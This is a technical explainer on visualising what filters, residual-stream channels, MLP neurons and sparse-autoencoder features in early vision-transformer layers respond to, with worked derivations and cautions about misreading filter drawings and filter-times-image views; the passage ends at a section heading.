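# Visualising what neurons and filters in early vision-transformer layers respond to

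## Patches, filters and neurons: the parts that can be visualised

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that splits an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence, using the transformer architecture originally built for text. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) set out the standard design. After training on large image collections, it matched or exceeded the convolutional networks that then dominated computer vision. The architecture of a convolutional network limits each early unit to a small window of pixels. A ViT has no such limit after its first step, so one has to look inside a trained network to learn what its early layers respond to.

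Looking inside a network usually means choosing a unit, which is any single number the network computes, and making a picture of the input that gives it a high value. A feature is a property of the input, such as a vertical edge or a shade of green, that the network represents and uses, whether or not a single unit encodes it. A picture can be made for every unit, but whether we can learn about a feature from it depends first on which unit it is, and therefore on the network's architecture.

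### From pixels to tokens

In the name ViT-B/16, B stands for "Base", the smallest of the three original model sizes, and 16 is the side of a patch in pixels. The model divides a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 patches, a grid of 14 by 14. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

The network flattens patch number p into a list of 768 values, $x_p$, and multiplies it by a learned matrix E, the patch embedding. The result is a token, a vector of D numbers that stands for the patch from then on. In ViT-B/16, D is also 768. The match is a coincidence (the "Large" model has 1,024 numbers per token), but it invites confusion between pixel values and token coordinates. Column j of E contains one weight for each pixel value of a patch. That column is a filter, and its output is the weighted sum

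$$x_p \cdot e_j = \sum_{i=1}^{768} x_{p,i}\,E_{ij}.$$

Much software stores the transpose of this matrix, so each filter is a row instead of a column. Either way, a filter has the shape of a patch, so its weights can be drawn directly as a small colour image. No later part of the network can be visualised this simply.

Two additions complete the input to the first block:

$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x_1E;\; x_2E;\; \dots;\; x_{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}.$$

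Here $x_{\text{class}}$ is the class token, a learned vector placed in front of the others, from which the network later classifies the image. $E_{\text{pos}}$ contains the position embeddings, one learned vector for each of the 197 places in the sequence, the same for every image. Without them, the blocks would have no information about where a patch lay. With them, two identical patches of sky in opposite corners give the same filter outputs but different tokens.

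### Inside block 1

ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks of identical form. The first computes

$$z'_1 = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_0)) + z_0, \qquad z_1 = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_1)) + z'_1.$$

Layer normalisation (LN) takes each token separately, subtracts the mean of its 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset.

MSA is multi-head self-attention, the only operation that moves information between patches. ViT-B/16 runs 12 copies of it, called heads, side by side. In each head, learned matrices turn every normalised token into a query q, a key k and a value v of 64 numbers each, and the head computes

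$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = Av.$$

Row i of A holds 197 positive weights that add up to 1, which set how much of each token's value goes into the new vector for token i. The network joins the outputs of the 12 heads end to end, multiplies them by another learned matrix, $U_{\text{msa}}$, and adds the result to the tokens.

The feed-forward layer, MLP in the formula, then works on each token alone:

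$$h = \mathrm{GELU}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_1)\,W_1 + b_1), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_1)) = h\,W_2 + b_2.$$

$W_1$ widens the token from 768 numbers to 3,072, $W_2$ brings it back to 768, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned constants. The nonlinearity is GELU(u) = u·Φ(u), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and takes large negative ones almost to zero. Each entry of h is one MLP neuron. The layer uses the same weights at every patch, so each neuron produces 196 values per image, which form its activation map when arranged on the 14 by 14 grid.

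Each half of the block adds its output to its input. The running total is the residual stream, and each of its 768 coordinates is a channel. The original filter output therefore remains in the sum after block 1, and later blocks add to it. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) cite these additions to explain why pictures of the same channel in different layers can look alike.

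### What can be visualised, and how much of the image it depends on

| Unit | How many in ViT-B/16 | Pixels that can affect it | Axes fixed by the architecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter output | 768 | One patch | No |
| Channel | 768 at each stage of the residual stream | One patch before block 1; the whole image after its attention layer | No |
| MLP neuron | 3,072 per block | The whole image | Yes |
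| Sparse-autoencoder entry | Chosen by the experimenter | The same as for the vector it is computed from | No; a separate training run finds the directions |

The receptive field grows from one patch to the whole image in the first attention layer. Softmax never returns an exact zero, so every patch contributes something to every token in block 1, and the block's MLP neurons come after this mixing. The class token is the same constant for every image when it enters block 1, but it depends on the image when it leaves the attention layer. The architecture permits this global mixing, but how far the early heads actually reach has to be measured. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some of them attend mostly to nearby patches.

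A filter's weights determine its output for any patch, but a preferred input for an MLP neuron is only one image and doesn't show how the neuron responds to others.

### Privileged axes

Suppose we replace the 768 channels of a trained ViT with 768 rotated ones, each a mixture of all the old channels. If the later weights can undo the rotation exactly, the new network gives the same output for every image, so its behaviour gives no reason to consider the old channels more meaningful than the new ones. A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture singles out, so later weights can't exactly undo a rotation away from them.

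For the residual stream the trick works. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning one that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Multiply everything that writes to the stream by Q: the patch embedding, the class token, the position embeddings, $U_{\text{msa}}$, $W_2$ and its constants. The tokens are now zQ where they used to be z. Then multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by the inverse, $Q^{\top}$. The first multiplication inside each attention or feed-forward layer gives

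$$(\mathrm{LN}(z)\,Q)(Q^{\top}W) = \mathrm{LN}(z)\,W,$$

the same numbers as before, so the queries, keys, values and MLP neurons do not change, and neither does the final classification. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove this for text transformers whose normalisation only divides a vector by its length, an operation that a rotation leaves alone.

Two further steps in a ViT's layer normalisation need care. The first scales each channel by its own gain, which does not commute with a rotation, but one can fold the gains into the matrix that follows and the offsets into that layer's biases. The second subtracts the mean. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this step distinguishes the all-ones direction, the vector with the same entry in every channel. Subtracting the mean and rotating give the same result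 in either order exactly when Q maps that vector to itself or to its negative. Rotations that fix the vector therefore leave the function unchanged, and they can still mix the remaining 767 dimensions freely. Ashkboos and colleagues remove this restriction by building the mean subtraction into the weights that write to the stream.

In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used the same freedom to align independently trained vision transformers. They applied a single orthogonal matrix to the residual stream and reordered the MLP neurons. Loss rose little or not at all along the straight line between the aligned sets of weights. A residual-stream channel in one trained ViT may therefore correspond to a direction in another rather than to a single channel.

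The filters also depend on the basis chosen for the stream. Rotating the stream turns the embedding matrix E into EQ, and each new filter is a weighted sum of all 768 old ones. The two sets may look completely different when drawn as images, even though the two networks produce the same output for every input.

MLP neurons are different because GELU acts on each of them separately, so rotating before GELU gives a different result from rotating after it. Suppose two neurons have inputs 1 and −1. GELU turns these into 0.84 and −0.16, and rotating that pair by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and 0.48. Rotating the inputs first gives 1.41 and 0, which GELU turns into 1.30 and 0. No fixed change to $W_2$ can correct this mismatch for all inputs. Theus and colleagues conclude that a GELU layer admits only permutations, meaning that its neurons can be reordered but not mixed. The basis is therefore privileged,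 which makes single neurons candidates for carrying one feature each. This doesn't show that they do, and many neurons are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated kinds of content.

There is less reason to visualise individual coordinates of queries, keys and values than individual channels. Within a head, the attention scores depend only on the product of the query and key matrices, so any invertible linear map of the 64 coordinates, including one that stretches them, can be applied to one matrix and cancelled in the other. The same holds for the value and output matrices. This is consistent with the images Ghiasi and colleagues synthesised. Those for the query, key and value coordinates were high-frequency patterns that made no sense to a viewer, whereas those for the 3,072 GELU outputs were readable. They suggest that too many features are packed into 768 dimensions. Their comparison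 can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the GELU layer is wider and also has a privileged basis.

The rotation argument concerns the function a network computes, but training can favour certain axes even where the function does not. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that in a language model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 channels in a typical layer took extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, large values should be spread over all of them. The effect remained when the normalisation was changed to one with no preferred axes. It was not necessary for performance, since versions trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers performed just as well. The paper provisionally attributes the effect to Adam, an optimiser that scales the update of each weight separately. A later post,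 *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this with a language model of 12 million parameters, which developed no privileged axes in its residual stream when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. These are text models, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their ViTs with Adam too. A channel of a real ViT may therefore be a little less arbitrary than the algebra suggests, but this is far from enough reason to read each channel as a feature.

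### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along directions that match no channel, a method is needed to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network, trained after the ViT and separately from it, that rewrites each vector of a layer as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. In the version that *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses, a vector x from the residual stream becomes

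$$s = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b.$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes one score per dictionary entry, TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero, and the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ adds up the matching directions, each weighted by its score. The vector b is a learned offset. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Because each vector can use only k entries, the dictionary reconstructs the data best when its entries represent things that recur in it, which researchers hope are features. Each entry's score can then be visualised like any other unit, using its top-activating patches and an activation map.

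*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes another common design, which has no fixed k. This design sets negative scores to zero and adds to the reconstruction error a penalty proportional to the sum of the scores. The technique came to vision from language models, where Bricken, Templeton and colleagues had extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023).

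Rotating the residual stream does no harm here, because the encoder and decoder can rotate with it and leave every score unchanged. The drawback is that the dictionary depends on choices outside the ViT, such as the dictionary's size and k, and reproduces the vectors only in part. The autoencoders accepted in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* left up to 15 per cent of the variance unexplained. Most of this literature calls the entries "features", but evidence is needed to establish whether an entry is a feature in the sense of something the network represents and uses.

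### Names and numbers in the literature

Papers use these terms differently enough to mislead readers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues count 12 layers in ViT-Base, excluding the patch embedding, but call the patch embedding "the first layer" when they inspect its filters. Their "MLP block" is half of what others call a block. Ghiasi and colleagues use "block" and "layer" interchangeably, and call a GELU output a "feature". *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses "raw neurons" for coordinates of the residual stream and numbers layers from 0. It reports annotating 200 entries per layer in three models, about 6,600 in all, which works out to eleven layers for a network of twelve blocks. A label such as "L0" therefore does not by itself identify a block.

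Some comparisons use relative depth instead. *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026) tests all three kinds of unit beyond the filters. It maps a relative depth d between 0 and 1 to block round(d(L − 1)) of a model with L blocks, again counting from 0.

From here on, a block is one attention layer followed by one feed-forward layer, and blocks are numbered from 1 after the patch embedding. "Early layers" means the patch embedding and roughly the first quarter of the blocks, which in ViT-B/16 are blocks 1 to 3. In a 12-block model, relative depths 0, 0.1 and 0.25 correspond to blocks 1, 2 and 4, so 0.25 is just outside the early layers. Each unit is called either a channel or an MLP neuron, rather than just a "neuron".

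## Drawing the patch-embedding filters themselves

To draw a filter of ViT-B/16, a plotting program lays out its 768 weights as 16 rows of 16 pixels with three numbers each, reversing the order in which the network flattened the patch. Weights can be negative and screen colours can't, so the program also has to shift and scale them. One common choice is

$$c_i = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{f_i}{2\max_k |f_k|},$$

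where $f_i$ is a weight and $c_i$ is the value shown on screen, between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness).

With this scale, a mid-grey pixel has zero weights, so the input there doesn't affect the filter's output. A light pixel has positive weights, so brightness there raises the output, and a dark pixel has negative weights. A reddish pixel has a larger weight for red than for green and blue.

The choice of scale affects how the filters look. Dividing each filter by its own largest weight makes a weak filter look as strong as its neighbours, while using one scale for all filters makes the weak ones nearly flat grey. Some programs map each filter's lowest weight to the darkest value and its highest to the brightest, so a weight of zero can appear as any shade. Most image software subtracts an average colour from the pixels before the patch embedding, so an input of zero usually represents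 a middling colour instead of black.

### The input that drives a filter hardest

For most units, finding the input that gives the highest response takes a search. For a filter it takes two lines of algebra. Let f be the filter and x a patch, so that the output is f·x. Many implementations add a learned constant, which raises every output equally and can't change which patch is best. A squared length is never negative, so

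$$0 \le \left\| \frac{x}{\|x\|} - \frac{f}{\|f\|} \right\|^2 = 2 - \frac{2\, f\cdot x}{\|f\|\,\|x\|}, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad f\cdot x \le \|f\|\,\|x\|.$$

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and its two sides are equal only when x is a positive multiple of f. Among all patches of a given norm (roughly, a given overall contrast), the one with the filter's own pattern therefore gives the largest response, so a drawing of the weights is also an exact drawing of the best input.

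In real images, each pixel value has its own limits, rather than the patch having a fixed norm. The output is a sum of terms $f_i x_i$, so if every value must lie between −1 and 1, the output is largest when $x_i$ is 1 for each positive weight and −1 for each negative one. The best input is therefore a two-level image, and its response is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In colour, the red, green and blue values of a pixel each take one of the two levels, so the image can contain up to eight colours.

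For a filter with two weights, (1, −0.5), an input equal to the weights produces an output of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, while the two-level input (1, −1) produces 1.5. But the two-level image is less informative than the weights, because it shows a pixel with a weight of 0.001 as strongly as a pixel with a weight of 1.

The derivation does not let us infer a patch's content from a filter's response. A filter reduces 768 values to one number, and adding any pattern orthogonal to f to the patch leaves that number unchanged. There are 767 independent patterns of this kind, so patches that look nothing like the filter can still produce a fairly high output.

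### What trained filters look like

The best-known picture of ViT filters, from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, shows the leading principal components of the filters rather than individual filters. They used ViT-L/32, the "Large" model with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Each patch has 3,072 values, and the model has 1,024 filters. Principal component analysis treats each filter as a point in a 3,072-dimensional space and finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction has the shape of a patch, so it can be drawn like a filter. The components looked to them like plausible basis functions, which are elementary patterns whose weighted sums can approximate the fine structure within a patch.

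They gave no reason for drawing components, but the freedom to rotate the residual stream supplies a good one. Single filters can change their look under a rotation Q, but the components depend only on the products of weights summed over all filters, and these stay the same:

$$(EQ)(EQ)^{\top} = E\,QQ^{\top}E^{\top} = EE^{\top}.$$

If the analysis first subtracts the average filter, the result still holds for every rotation that layer normalisation permits, because those rotations either preserve or reverse the all-ones direction. The components therefore describe the whole patch embedding and do not depend on the choice of axes. Their signs are arbitrary, so light and dark can be swapped in any of them. A component's value is a weighted sum of channels rather than the value of any single channel, so a component is not a unit.

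Principal component analysis can also make structure look more spread out than it is in the individual filters. If a layer contained only small edge-shaped filters, scattered evenly over the patch, its principal components would still be close to waves spanning the whole patch. In *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*, Karim and Wildes (2023) compared the first 28 ViT components with the 96 first-layer filters of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They observed oriented structure in both, but spread over a wider area in the ViT, and considered this consistent with a transformer's ability to relate distant parts of an image. Because they compared components with individual filters, the analysis alone could have produced the wider spread. The ViT filters also act on one patch at a time, so they cannot show how far attention reaches.

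For individual filters, the most complete count comes from *Further Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision Models*, an informal, undated set of slides in which Ottlik sorted all 384 filters of DeiT-S/16 by eye. DeiT-S/16 is a small ViT with an altered training procedure.

| Ottlik's category | Filters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 311 | 81% |
| Regular, but darker | 36 | 9% |
| Almost one colour | 19 | 5% |
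| Solid colour | 14 | 4% |
| Very dark | 4 | 1% |

The slides do not define "regular", and nobody else repeated the sorting, so the boundaries between categories are one person's judgement. The solid-colour group is the easiest to interpret. Each of these filters gives every pixel about the same weights, so it measures the average colour of the patch, or the average of one colour minus another. This group and the near-uniform group together make up about 9 per cent of the layer.

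Ottlik suggests that the very dark filters might not matter, because a layer normalisation follows. If "dark" means that the weights are close to zero, this is only partly right. The normalisation rescales all the channels of a token together, so a channel that is weak relative to the others stays weak unless its learned gain amplifies it. The model also adds a position embedding to each channel, so a channel with a weak filter may carry mostly information about position.

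The sorting is also weak evidence that the channels are not arbitrary. If training left the axes in a random orientation, each filter would be a random mixture of the same components, so the filters should look broadly alike. The 14 solid-colour filters and 311 patterned ones do not fit that expectation well. This agrees with evidence from language models that the Adam optimiser favours certain axes, but it rests on a count by eye on one model.

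Ottlik found the first-layer filters of InceptionV1, a convolutional network, mostly interpretable, with many colour contrasts and Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a striped pattern that fades towards its borders and responds to edges or stripes of one orientation and width. InceptionV1 applies a nonlinearity to each first-layer output separately, which gives those outputs a privileged basis, while a ViT applies none until later. This could explain part of the difference between their filters.

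The same caution applies to ConvMixer, a network that Trockman and Kolter (2022) built in *Patches Are All You Need?* to test how much of the ViT's success comes from patches and how much from attention. It starts with a patch embedding like a ViT's but uses convolutions afterwards. It applies a nonlinearity to each filter's output straight away, so its individual filters are better candidates for inspection than a ViT's. Trockman and Kolter drew all the patch-embedding filters of two models, with patches of 14 and 7 pixels. They describe Gabor-like filters, "colorful globs", rough edge detectors and some filters that were essentially noise. They thought the noise might mean that the models needed stronger regularisation, longer training or more data.

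The filters for the smaller patches looked like shrunken versions of those for the larger ones. But increasing the patch size of one ConvMixer from 7 to 14 pixels, with everything else kept equal, lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, from 81.4 to 78.9 per cent. Patch embeddings can evidently look alike in networks that perform differently. The researchers could not explain the drop from the drawings, and they warned against reading too much into the learned filters.

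More recent plots suggest that the training method affects how the filters look. In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025) built vision transformers whose internal vectors change in a prescribed way when the image is rotated by a quarter turn or mirrored. They trained the models with either DeiT III, which learns from class labels, or DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and plotted the first 16 principal components for each of six types of filter. DINOv2 appeared to give more high-frequency patterns (finer alternations of light and dark), while DeiT III appeared to give clearer ones. DeiT III also seemed to produce a round pattern among the filters whose output does not change when the image is rotated or mirrored.

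Nordström and colleagues report a similar contrast between ordinary ViTs trained with the two recipes, but their plots show only the modified networks. We also can't conclude from the plots that labels caused the difference, because the recipes used different optimisers, losses and training lengths. The DeiT III runs lasted 400 passes through ImageNet, and the DINOv2 runs about 100 (125,000 steps of 1,024 images). If longer training smooths out noise-like filters, as Trockman and Kolter suspected for ConvMixer, DINOv2's shorter schedule could explain some of the fine texture.

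### A filter is not the content that accompanies its response

A filter with a light half and a dark half has a high output when the patch also contains a light half and a dark half. But the patches that produce high outputs in a collection of photographs may look quite different, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated.

The simplest case to work out is one where pixel values follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Let S be their covariance matrix, whose entry in row i and column k measures how pixels i and k vary together. Write y = f·x for the response. The covariance between the patch and the response is Sf, and the variance of the response is $f^{\top}Sf$. Now split the patch into a part proportional to y and a remainder:

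$$x = \frac{Sf}{f^{\top}Sf}\,y + r.$$

The remainder r is uncorrelated with y by construction. For Gaussian variables, that makes it independent of y, so its average is zero at every value of the response. The average patch at response y is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] = \frac{Sf}{f^{\top}Sf}\,y.$$

It has the shape of Sf, which matches the shape of f only in special cases, such as when the pixels are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

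Two pixels are enough to show how far apart the shapes can be. Give each pixel a variance of 1, let their correlation be 0.9, and take the filter (1, −0.5) again:

$$Sf = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.55 \\ 0.40 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two weights have opposite signs, so the drawn filter shows a light pixel beside a dark one. But in the patches that produce a positive response, both pixels are light on average.

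Both pictures are correct, but they show different things. The filter's own pattern, (1, −0.5), gives a response of 1.25. The average patch at that response is about (1.96, 1.43), since 1.96 − 0.5 × 1.43 is also 1.25. It needs much more contrast to reach this response, but under this distribution it is about 30 times as probable as the filter's pattern, because neighbouring pixels rarely differ in sign. In general, for a correlation r between the pixels, Sf is (1 − 0.5r, r − 0.5), so the second entry is positive only when r exceeds 0.5, and at weaker correlations the average patch has the same signs as the filter.

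The same happens in a full patch. Across natural patches, smooth variations of brightness have a large variance and fine stripes have a small one. Suppose a smooth pattern has variance 100 and a striped pattern has variance 1, and a filter contains the stripes with weight 1 and the smooth pattern with weight 0.1. Multiplying by S leaves the stripes at 1 and raises the smooth pattern to 10. The drawing of the filter then shows stripes, but the content that usually accompanies its response is smooth. Even a filter of random noise tends to have a smooth accompanying pattern, so a smooth pattern is not evidence that the filter has learned anything.

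Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained linear models to decode mental states from brain recordings and then drew the weights as maps of the brain. Haufe and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that a sensor can receive a large weight even if its signal is statistically independent of the brain process being decoded. The model may use such a sensor to cancel noise shared with an informative sensor. They call the weights a filter, and they show how to convert it into an activation pattern, which describes how the process appears in each sensor. For a single output, this amounts to multiplying the weights by the covariance as above. Which one to use depends on the purpose. For example, a surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a process originates, and the weights can be misleading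 about that.

The pattern for a ViT filter is easy to estimate by subtracting the average patch from each patch in a large sample, multiplying each result by the filter's response to it, and averaging the products. This average estimates Sf whatever the distribution of the pixels. But because natural patches are not Gaussian, Sf is only the best linear prediction of the patch from the response, and the true average patch at very high responses can differ from it.

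### Frozen random filters

An experiment on training stability gives reason to doubt that a ViT needs trained patch-embedding filters, even though their structure suggests that it does. In *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Chen, Xie and He (2021) trained ViTs without labels using MoCo v3, which teaches the network to give similar output vectors to two crops of the same image and different vectors to crops of different images. Accuracy sometimes dipped suddenly during training, and they traced each dip to a spike in the gradients, the signals that update the weights. The spike appeared first in the patch embedding and only tens of steps later in the last layers.

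They therefore left the patch embedding at its random starting values and trained everything after it. They measured the result with linear probing, which trains only a linear classifier on top of the finished network. ViT-B/16 reached 73.4 per cent on ImageNet after 100 passes through the data, 1.7 points more than with learned filters at the same learning rate. At two smaller learning rates, the gains were 0.4 and 0.6 points. Repeated runs of one configuration often differed by 0.1 to 0.3 points, so the 1.7-point gain is well outside that range and the 0.4-point gain is close to it.

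Random filters also raised accuracy with three other self-supervised methods, by 0.8 points with SimCLR, 1.3 with BYOL and 0.6 with SwAV (from 65.8 to 66.4 per cent). MoCo v3 with random filters reached 76.5 per cent when training was extended to 300 passes.

A random projection can work because it need not lose information. In ViT-B/16, E is a square matrix, and a random square matrix is almost certain to be invertible, so the pixels can be recovered from the token. Chen and colleagues give this explanation, but it doesn't cover their ViT-S/16, which has only 384 channels. Its random projection discards half of the dimensions of a patch, yet the model still reached 72.5 per cent after 300 passes. Correlations between pixels probably help, because they confine most of the variation in natural patches to far fewer than 768 dimensions.

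Later layers can also contain filters that the first one lacks. Ignoring layer normalisation, applying a matrix W in block 1 to a token xE gives xEW, so its effective weights on the pixels are the columns of EW. If E is invertible, then for any pattern g there is a vector w with Ew = g, so block 1 can contain an edge detector even if every column of E is noise. Drawing the columns of EW would reveal such a detector, and rotating the residual stream would not change the drawing. For the MLP neurons of block 1, EW captures only the direct path from the patch and omits whatever attention has added to the token.

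The experiment shows that a ViT can reach competitive accuracy without learned filters, at least in self-supervised training. It does not show that random filters are better. Training with learned filters was unstable, and the gain from random filters grew with the learning rate, so the comparison mixes the effect of the filters with the effect of stability. Chen and colleagues regard the instability as an optimisation problem that concerns all layers, and training with the random projection could still become unstable if the learning rate was too high. The experiment also did not test whether a trained network could do without its learned filters if they were replaced with random ones, which is a separate question because the later layers have adapted to the learned filters.

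Before interpreting filters drawn from a downloaded model, it is therefore worth checking how the model was trained. In a MoCo v3 checkpoint, the patch-embedding weights are still the random starting values, so a noisy drawing shows nothing about what the model learned from images. Fine-tuning can change these weights if the patch embedding is unfrozen, as *A Study on Self-Supervised Pretraining for Vision Problems in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2024) did with its MoCo v3 models. Filters drawn from such a model show the random starting weights plus any changes from fine-tuning.

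## Multiplying a filter with an image

A drawn filter looks the same whatever image the network receives. To show what a filter does with a particular photograph, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Transformer Visualization*, multiplied the filter by the photograph. They used a pretrained ViT with 768 channels and 196 patches. Many of the resulting pictures contain recognisable animals, and the researchers concluded that the network represents rich information about objects even before block 1. Whether the pictures support this depends on how much of the animal comes from the filter rather than the photograph.

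### Building the view

For filter $f_j$ and patch $x_p$, the view at that patch is the pixel-by-pixel product

$$V^0_{p,j} = f_j \odot x_p,$$

where ⊙ multiplies the entries in matching positions. The product has 16 × 16 × 3 entries, like the patch, so it can be drawn as a small colour image. Putting the 196 products of one filter in the positions of their patches gives a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the filter view of the whole image.

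To picture a token, Nguyen and colleagues stack the products of all 768 filters at one patch and overlay them. If overlaying means adding, the result simplifies to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{768} f_j \odot x_p = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{768} f_j\Big) \odot x_p,$$

which is the patch multiplied by one fixed pattern, the sum of all the filters. Averaging would only make it dimmer. Either way, the overlay contains no more detail than the view of a single filter.

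The channel itself has the value

$$z^0_{p,j} = \sum_{i=1}^{768} \left(V^0_{p,j}\right)_i + b_j + \left(E_{\text{pos}}\right)_{p,j},$$

where $b_j$ is the constant that many implementations add and the last term comes from the position embedding. The view omits both of these terms. More importantly, it shows the 768 products before the network adds them up. Wherever the weights are not zero, dividing the view by the filter gives back the original pixels, so the view still contains almost everything in the patch. The channel contains only one number.

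Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that in a linear system, a weight multiplied by its input is that input's contribution to the output. Multiplying a filter with an image therefore shows exactly which pixels raised the filter's output and which lowered it, as long as the viewer can see the signs of the products.

### Three patches and one filter

A greyscale patch of 2 by 2 pixels shows what happens when the signs are lost. Both rows of the filter are (1, −1), so it measures how much brighter the left column is than the right. The result also depends on how the software encodes brightness. In *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, Gosthipaty and Paul (2022) scale images for the original ViT from −1 to 1, so black becomes −1 and mid-grey becomes 0. The table uses both this scale and the simpler one from 0 to 1.

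| Pixel scale | Each row of the patch | Each row of the view | Filter output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | (0.5, 0.5), uniform | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | (1, 0), bright on the left | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 0 to 1 | (0, 1), bright on the right | (0, −1) | −2 |
| −1 to 1 | (1, 1), uniform | (1, −1) | 0 |
| −1 to 1 | (1, −1), bright on the left | (1, 1) | 4 |
| −1 to 1 | (−1, 1), bright on the right | (−1, −1) | −4 |

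The filter's output is zero for the uniform patches, but their views are not blank. A view shows each product separately, while the output is the sum of the products, in which positive and negative values cancel. A bright region in a view is therefore not evidence that the filter responds to that region.

Suppose the program displays absolute values. On the scale from 0 to 1, the left-bright and right-bright patches each light up one column, with the same brightness. The viewer can tell which side is bright, but the patch already showed that. The viewer can't tell that one output is 2 and the other is −2. On the scale from −1 to 1, every pixel is fully lit in all three displays, so they look identical even though the outputs are 0, 4 and −4.

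Rescaling each small view so that its lowest value is black and its highest is white causes a different confusion. The three patches on the scale from 0 to 1 then all appear as a white column beside a black one.

Nguyen and colleagues do not say how they turned negative products into colours, so their pictures do not show whether a lit area raised or lowered a channel. They published their code, and anyone who reuses it should check this step before interpreting a picture. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps for ImageNet photographs, but they were mapping the evidence for an object class. The sign can be a distraction there, because an object such as a ball can be darker or lighter than its background. The sign matters for a filter, because outputs of 4 and −4 give the rest of the network different information.

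A readable filter view needs a colour scale with a neutral shade for zero, the same scale for all patches, and each patch's sum printed beside it. Without the position term, those sums form the filter's activation map, which has 196 numbers, compared with 150,528 in the view.

### Why random filters show the object too

Pixel values change abruptly at the edge of an object. The products change with them unless the weights there are close to zero, so the outline can appear in the view of any filter. Smilkov and colleagues warn that when a map is multiplied by the input image, a black and white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the product even if the map has none. They also note that a pixel with value 0 never shows up. A black ball therefore disappears from the view if black is 0, as do mid-grey objects on the scale from −1 to 1.

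Random weights make the effect easy to calculate. Let each weight $w_i$ be an independent random number with mean zero and average absolute value m. Then, for a fixed image,

$$\mathbb{E}[w_i x_i] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|w_i x_i| = m\,|x_i|.$$

When averaged over many random filters, the signed view is blank, but the absolute view shows the image with each pixel replaced by its absolute value. A single random filter gives a speckled version of this, but the object is still easy to see because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

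Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested the same kind of product in deep networks. A saliency map marks the pixels that are supposed to matter for a classification. One common version multiplies each pixel by the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel. For a single filter, that gradient is the filter itself, so this map is the same as the filter view.

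They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network, with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. The bird in their example image remained recognisable after they had randomised several blocks, but the rank correlation between the original and new signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports a similar case in which the product still showed the shape of a handwritten 3 for a model fitted on randomised data.

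The control for a filter view is to repeat it with random filters, using the same image and colour scale. A stricter control shuffles the trained filter's weights separately within each colour channel. This keeps the filter's output the same for every uniformly coloured patch and changes only the spatial pattern of the weights. If the object is as clear in the control as in the original, its visibility is not evidence of what the filter has learned. Nguyen and colleagues report no such comparison. The frozen random filters that Chen and colleagues used in MoCo v3 would also produce views with recognisable animals.

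Nguyen and colleagues also give the filters' size as a reason to expect them to be object-like. A 16 × 16 × 3 filter has 768 weights, against 27 for a 3 × 3 × 3 filter in a convolutional network and 75 for a 5 × 5 × 3 one. A larger filter can contain a more elaborate pattern, but it acts on one patch at a time, so no single calculation includes the whole of an elephant that covers fifty patches. The elephant is recognisable in the view because of the arrangement of the patches, which the drawing program takes from the photograph. Supporting their claim that filters 714 and 732 respond most strongly to different animals would require comparing the filters' outputs over many images.

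### Carrying the view into later blocks

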